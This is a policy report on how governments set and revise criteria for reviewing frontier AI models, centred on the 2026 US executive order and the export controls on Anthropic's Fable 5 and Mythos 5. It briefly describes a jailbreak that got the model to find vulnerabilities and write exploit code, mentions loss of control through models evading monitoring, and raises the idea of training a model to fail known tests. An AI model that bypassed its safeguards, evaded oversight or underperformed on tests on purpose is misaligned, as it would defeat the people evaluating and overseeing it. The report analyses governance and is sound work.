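# Stable criteria for government review of frontier AI models: how risk categories are set and revised

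## What a review criterion is and what makes it predictable

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 no longer is. In the past few years, governments have begun to examine frontier models for severe dangers, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Here, a review is any official procedure that assesses a model, or the developer's own account of it, against a criterion, with some consequence for the developer. How well a developer can predict the outcome depends on how officials write the criterion, who may change it, and what power they have to enforce it.

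### Approval, testing, reporting and restriction

Few governments "approve" AI models, though people often use that word. In an approval system, a product stays off the market until a regulator clears it, so a regulator that does nothing has in effect refused. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe such a system as licensing and certification for development, production and marketing, in which the company must first demonstrate safety. They draw on the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture, and a reactor builder needs a permit to construct and a licence to operate.

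The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests AI models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and every major US developer had signed up, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Participation is also voluntary under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, dispute how voluntary this is in practice.

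Duties to assess and report are legally binding, but they don't require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted to require transparency and incident reporting.

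Governments can also act after a model is released. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Most current systems therefore combine testing, reporting and later restriction, and are not approval systems. China's registration of generative AI services comes closest to an approval system. The distinction is less clear in practice than in law, though. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), which opposes licensing, warns that even a system that stops short of licensing can leave developers unsure how much say the government has over a release.

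### The parts of a criterion

Suppose a statute required any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to be tested for its ability to help with biological weapons. In a controlled trial under outside supervision, novices would attempt a set of laboratory-planning tasks, some using the model and others using only a search engine. If those using the model completed the tasks twice as often, the developer would have to withhold the model until it had added safeguards. The agency could change the tasks or the numbers once a year if it published its reasons and gave 90 days' notice.

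That provision has six working parts:

- The risk domain is the field of harm that the review examines, here biological weapons.
- The coverage trigger decides whether a model comes under review at all, here 10^26 operations.
- The decision threshold is the level at which something must happen, here a doubling of the novices' success rate. Specialists call such an improvement over other available help "uplift".
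- The evidence standard fixes what counts as proof. Without the controlled trial, a developer could cite an internal quiz and a critic could cite an anecdote.
- The consequence is what the developer must then do or stop doing.
- The revision rule lays down who may change any of this, when, on what grounds and with how much warning.

Public debate regularly confuses the coverage trigger with the decision threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, distinguishes the two. A model's capability is an imperfect proxy for its risk, and the amount of computation used to train it is an even less direct one. So officials can use a compute figure as a first filter, but should not base a high-stakes decision directly on it.

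Computation is a crude filter, but developers need to know early whether a rule applies to them, and they can estimate a model's computation before training, though not its danger. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that capabilities can emerge unexpectedly during training, so it makes little sense to impose a pre-training duty only on models that have certain capabilities.

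### The risk domains

Reviewers draw on a common stock of domains.

- Cyber covers models that find and exploit flaws in software, or that let an unskilled attacker do so.
- Biological risk is help with obtaining, altering, growing or releasing a pathogen. It gets special attention because a contagious agent can do harm far beyond the means of whoever released it.
- Chemical risk is help with making and delivering toxic agents.
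- Radiological and nuclear risk concerns the spread of radioactive material and the building of nuclear weapons. Laws usually bundle these with the biological and chemical domains as CBRN.
- Loss of control means a model acting outside the direction or restraint of the people responsible for it, for instance by evading their monitoring.
- Automated AI research means models doing the work of building their successors. The danger is indirect: development could outrun the people overseeing it. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, reported that AI had written nearly all the code of two agent products, Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex.
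- Manipulation is the use of models to shift the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people.

Official lists of risk categories differ. Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by cyber capability alone. CAISI's tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The US state bills compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, all cover CBRN, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, and the European Union adds large-scale manipulation. Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Unlike CAISI's published focus, his list includes automated research and leaves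 out chemical weapons.

This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what a review is for. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress summarises, sorts frontier risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects such as mass job displacement. None of the lists above includes job displacement. It may well prove a large harm, but it is hard to see how testing a single model would detect it.

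### Training compute, with a worked example

Whether a model is covered by review usually depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This total is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is measured in operations per second, and even specialists confuse the two in their papers.

For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its guidelines to the AI Act:

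C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

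6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Both thresholds were still in place in October 2026, when Rijo (2026) compared them in *Explaining frontier model*.

The European formula counts only active parameters, which in a mixture-of-experts model are the ones used for any given token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of such models, applies the formula this way. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters in total and 200 billion active, someone who wrongly used the total would get 1.2 × 10^26 and place the model above the Californian line as well.

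A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. With the Commission's figures for a common Nvidia chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved), the example comes to about 13.5 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for four weeks. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. An estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 is far enough above the 10^25 threshold that this margin doesn't matter, but a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 could be over the threshold, since the true figure might be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

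Someone also has to decide which operations count toward the total. Under the European Commission guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore have much of its parent's ability even though little of the parent's compute counts toward its total.

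A fixed threshold also comes to cover different kinds of models over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^25 at the frontier and 10^26 above it. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, counts at least 30 models over 10^25 and only a handful over 10^26 by June 2025, but projects 357 and 239, respectively, by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, both thresholds will by then cover many models well behind the leading ones, without any change to the law.

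### Rules, standards and the case for stability

A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. Drivers can check the speedometer before they break the rule, but a police officer or judge decides exactly what the standard requires after the driver has acted. Schuett and colleagues, who call standards "principles", apply the same distinction to AI. Their example of a principle is that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and their example of a rule is that developers must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release. Like many AI criteria, this rule is less precise than it looks, because it states a clear duty but depends on a vague term, in this case "dangerous".

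The usual argument for firm, stable criteria is that they encourage investment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The developer commits much of that before anyone knows what the model can do. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, defended the Commission's guidelines by saying that legal certainty lets companies "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The argument is plausible, but neither source measures how much uncertainty reduces investment.

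Stable published criteria also treat competitors alike. When only some companies know the rules, the others have to guess at them when they plan. Stan (2026) made this complaint about the unpublished US framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

Predictable criteria also protect against arbitrary decisions, a concern that crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute expects discretionary review to punish companies that are out of political favour. The progressive Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. These scenarios are hypothetical, but an outsider could not rule them out where officials hold back releases on "unspecified criteria",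 as the advocacy group ARI puts it.

However, a fixed list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the assumption that more training compute meant more capability. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its strength from reinforcement learning and from longer "thinking" when in use. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover large developers, identified for instance by annual research spending, than individual models.

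Developers can also game firm rules. A developer who knows the threshold can train a model to fall just below it, or choose whichever method of counting compute gives the lower total. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. They recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They state several assumptions behind this advice, including that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. The largest developers probably can, but a smaller company that has never seen the criteria may not be able to, and Stan's complaint applies most strongly to such companies.

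The two sides are less opposed than they seem, since a criterion can be firm while it is in force and still be revised later. A highway authority, for example, may lower a speed limit so long as it changes the signs before it fines anyone under the new limit. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expects any threshold to end up covering too much, too little or both, so it wants the law to include an updating mechanism from the start. Developers need to know in advance which parts of the criterion can change, who can change them and how much notice they will get.

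### Five questions for any system

1. What does the review cover? A developer should be able to answer before training begins, for both the risk domains and the coverage trigger. A compute line allows this with some arithmetic. A classified threshold does not, and in October 2026 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the US framework covered.

2. What must someone show, and who carries the burden? In an approval system the developer must prove safety. Under Article 93 the burden runs the other way for one kind of measure: the European Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation before it can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk.

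3. Who decides, and by when? Executive Order 14409 gives the designation of models to the director of the National Security Agency. It contains no deadline for an answer, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns could unsettle development planning.

4. How can the criteria change? The answer should name the person or body with the power, the permissible grounds and the notice period. The White House order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process and contains no requirement to warn developers when it changes.

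5. How can a developer contest a decision? A European developer whose model crosses the compute line may argue to the European Commission that the model lacks the capabilities the line stands for. The US order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and a developer who wants to dispute a designation must do so without a published standard to argue from.

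## The US federal review of 2026: a classified cyber threshold and two restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital or a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The announcement partly motivated Executive Order 14409, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and within four weeks his administration had restricted two companies' newest models. The review process the order called for did not exist yet, so officials used other means both times.

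### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order gave three officials 60 days to set up a review. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

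The officials first had to build a classified benchmark to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order's wording, the NSA director decides the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this power as also covering the designation of each model, which would mean that one official both sets the standard and applies it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

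Their second job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer may use it to ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and may help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, get the model, though people often describe the period as a wait before public release. Section 3 doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

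The clause at the end of section 3 of the order disclaiming any mandatory licensing limits only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 leaves all the agencies' other legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The classified threshold determines only which models qualify for early government access. The order does not set a capability level at which a developer must hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards, or define what would count as proof. Because the threshold measures only cyber capability, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would fall below it.

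A voluntary process can also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out while the two sides still disagree. The process allows the developer to release the model, but in practice it would have to weigh possible legal and financial retaliation.

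An earlier draft had a 90-day review. Trump dropped it in May after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly helped persuade him to hold off, and withdrew his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. That explains the number politically, but nobody has publicly offered a technical reason for it, such as an estimate of how long it takes to test a model's cyber abilities properly.

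### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain an individual licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

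Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as a way for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence. One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

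Officials gave more than one reason for the decision. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood the officials' concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's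 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

Anthropic could fix the problem if it was the jailbreak, but could only wait if it was the government's own systems.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fuller account of the jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no help they couldn't already get from other models.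 The government may have had other evidence, or may have worried about what the next jailbreak would make possible, but it has published no technical evaluation that would settle the question.

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to revise the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to revise the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government,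 according to DW. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to say what level of protection would have prevented the letter.

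Anthropic's own diagnosis was that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four scales:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find the technique.

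A jailbreak would score high if it worked on the first try, worked for many kinds of attack, and gave even experts a large advantage. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first scale. The draft is the closest thing to a decision threshold that came out of the episode, but it has no legal force, and Anthropic did not specify a score at which the government should step in.

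### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the letter was new. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. People who use Fable 5 type questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

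Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, though slowly and with difficulty, yet the rules expressly exclude finished software from this kind of export.

The military-intelligence ground also fits awkwardly, because that regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

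On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's powers.

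### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies instead of the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). No known order or licence requirement compelled the restriction. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and was limiting access "at their request". It had also told the government about the partners' participation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described the change of plan as bad news.

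The request concerned national security, but the government didn't publish a finding about GPT-5.6 or a standard the model had to meet. The Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, which cites Axios. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, which ended the restriction after 13 days. Although the Commerce Department approved the release, it has only a consulting role in the order's own review.

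OpenAI said it was taking this "short-term step" because it offered the best path to broad availability, and that it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. It also wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases. This was reasonable, since the next developer couldn't tell from the request or the clearance what to do.

### What the two developers could have known

Anthropic was not taken entirely by surprise. It had worked with the government for weeks on the approach behind the executive order, and the government had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to the official quoted in Transformer, the administration had also tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. If so, Anthropic knew that some officials objected.

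Anthropic could not have known what would satisfy the government. The order was a week old when Fable 5 came out, and the benchmark was not due until August. The published opinions on export law indicated that Anthropic needed no licence. The company had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect and that someone would find narrow jailbreaks. No public rule suggested that one such discovery could take the model off the market.

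OpenAI was better placed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It could guess that a model of similar ability would attract the government's attention, and it spoke to officials before the launch. But it had no published test to pass and no deadline to wait for, so it could promise customers only that GPT-5.6 would be generally available "in the coming weeks".

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. This is slightly overstated, since officials may have had private criteria. But their public statements are consistent with the claim, and a company planning a release could not have known whether such criteria existed.

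This was partly due to timing, because officials were dealing with a new kind of model while still developing their review process. With a finished framework, they might have given the next developer a better answer.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House has kept it private (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

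On 4 August officials went through the evaluation framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Companies that weren't invited were not told what the framework contained. Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller labs in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

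Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks". People can use a closed model only through its developer. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".

"State-of-the-art" is relative, so whether a model meets it depends partly on what competitors release during its training. A model that would have led the field when training began might rank third by the time it is finished. "National security risks" could mean only the cyber abilities in the executive order, or it could also include help with biological or chemical weapons, so a developer who has heard the definition still doesn't know which dangers to test for.

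The same sources said that during the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access in detail. They also said that officials from several parts of the administration take part and that no single office runs the review. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, because late versions have their final safeguards. However, developers then learn of a problem when it is most expensive, after they have paid for training and while customers are waiting.

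The framework excludes open models and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is the clearest criterion in the document and the hardest to defend on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. One reason for the gap is that a voluntary American process has no leverage over foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exclusion also covers American developers of open models, whom the government could have invited to take part.

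The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its publication that month. On 13 October Conner wrote that it was still unpublished, and that nobody outside could say who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public account describes a revision of the framework or an extension to biology or chemistry, but officials could have made either change without outsiders noticing because the text is unpublished.

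### CAISI and the September accord

CAISI's tests in biology and chemistry don't fill the gap in section 3, because its agreements with developers give it access to models but don't set a level that a model must stay below. According to the Congressional Research Service, the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let CAISI's parent agency "receive access to major new models" before and after release, but didn't provide for telling the public the results. A worrying result has no automatic legal effect, so another official must decide what to do about it, under some other power.

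Developers could still work out roughly where the threshold lay by comparing published test results with what the government did next. This has apparently become harder. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

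The accord is voluntary, but its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also plans a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety.

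None of the reported terms sets a criterion for reviewing a model. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but the company chooses what those controls are meant to prevent and how strict they should be. Two companies could pass equally good audits with quite different thresholds for cyber capability. Amodei said at the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

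### The argument for secrecy

The White House has not explained why it is keeping the framework private. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside input, or something else. However, there is a serious two-part case for keeping at least the test secret.

A published cyber test could help attackers. Testers need realistic systems and weaknesses to measure whether a model can break into a power company's network. The list of tasks would show which kinds of attack the government fears most, and perhaps which it can't yet stop. The threshold could also show an adversary how capable a model can be before American officials look at it.

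Second, developers could train for a published test, even by accident. If the test questions are on the internet, they may end up in a model's training data, and its score then no longer measures what it can do with an unfamiliar system. A developer who wanted to avoid designation could also train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Schools keep exam papers secret for much the same reason, but they publish the syllabus.

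Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that the government can publish the trigger for review and keep the test secret. She says it has long done this with export thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, which let companies look up whether a product was controlled while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, with classified attack tests behind it. Officials would also state, in unclassified form, which categories of capability lead to designation, what evidence they need, and how the NSA director decides. This is meant to let developers predict, before a training run finishes, whether the government will want to review the model.

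This is a good answer on coverage. Neither argument for secrecy applies to a statement such as "we review models that can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help". Attackers learn almost nothing from it, and developers can't use it to train a model to pass tests they haven't seen.

Making the cyber threshold public would have helped less in June, because Anthropic and OpenAI already knew that their models were at the frontier and that the government was interested. They lacked a decision threshold. The argument for keeping that secret is stronger, because a precise account of the safeguards the government considers sufficient could also show an attacker what to target. Even so, officials could publish the questions they ask. Anthropic's four scales for jailbreaks are public, and they don't reveal how to jailbreak Fable 5.

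Secrecy also reduces accuracy, because outside researchers who can't see a benchmark can't point out that its tasks are too easy, or that a model did badly only because the testers gave it poor tools. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected more broadly that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

### "De facto licensing" and the case for an emergency power

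The Center for American Progress argues that the government now runs a licensing system in all but name, built from steps that together let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. On this account, the export controls on Anthropic serve as a threat to every other developer. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October piece on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent sources. But people with different views have made the same charge. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because the Fable decision had no formal test or agreed threshold behind it. The Foundation for American Innovation post describes a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval.

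The Center calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's no-licensing clause. This is legally doubtful, because the clause limits what section 3 authorises and Commerce acted under a different statute. The description fits the politics better, since companies had just heard that review was voluntary and then saw the government take a competitor's product off the market.

The label fits GPT-5.6 closely, because OpenAI had planned an open launch, held it back at the government's request, and went ahead after Commerce approved. It fits Fable 5 less well. That model was already on sale, so its removal looks more like a product recall. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, which appears to be the kind of cooperation the order describes. Officials are therefore not holding back every frontier model. But a developer can't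 tell in advance how its model will be treated, so the most cautious response is to act as though it needs permission.

Many of these critics also think that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. A serious weakness may be discovered only after a model is in use, too late for a pre-release review to help, and writing an ordinary regulation takes far longer than an attacker needs to exploit the weakness. The executive order contains no procedure for this, so officials who believed that Fable 5 was dangerous had to find legal authority elsewhere. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

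The Center wants Congress to consider a power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. On the day it lost access to its own product, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills now before Congress would replace the order with something of this kind.

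A law can set predictable limits on an emergency power even though nobody can list every emergency beforehand. If a restriction lapsed after 30 days unless a court extended it, for example, a developer could plan for the worst case. Lutnick's letter instead applied "until further notice", and even the partial exemption came with a warning that he might change it.

Mayer Brown points to a more modest option under existing law. Once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a control on models with those features, using a category of the export list meant for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least all know which thresholds concern the government.

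### Two proposals for repairing the review

De Mooy would keep pre-release review but add procedural rules. Besides a public trigger, she wants a maximum length for the review, with release as the default when the time runs out. To hold a model longer, officials would have to invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction, with a written rationale tied to published standards. Such a default would have mattered to OpenAI, which could not tell from the order when the review period had started or what would happen when it ended.

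De Mooy also wants published criteria for trusted partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside the process knew how they had qualified. This affects competition as well as safety, because a bank that gets a powerful security tool weeks before its rivals has an advantage. Under the proposal, a developer who lost a decision would receive the evidence and reasoning, apart from narrow national security redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failure could end the programme unless lawmakers renewed it.

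The default to release is the most debatable of these demands. It presses officials to finish, but it also rewards developers who answer questions slowly, and it could let a dangerous model out because a short-staffed agency ran out of time. CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. De Mooy's scheme partly addresses these problems by allowing a limited delay while officials wait for more evidence.

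The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA director's double role of writing the test and marking it, which leaves nobody with the relevant expertise in a position to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These non-profit bodies work under long-term government contracts and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, so they could work with a classified benchmark. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

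Such centres are more independent of the AI companies than of the government. They depend on federal sponsors for funding, and the Federation counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. They might well notice a badly designed test, but they would be less likely to resist a sponsor who wanted a particular answer about a particular company, which is what the Center for American Progress worries about.

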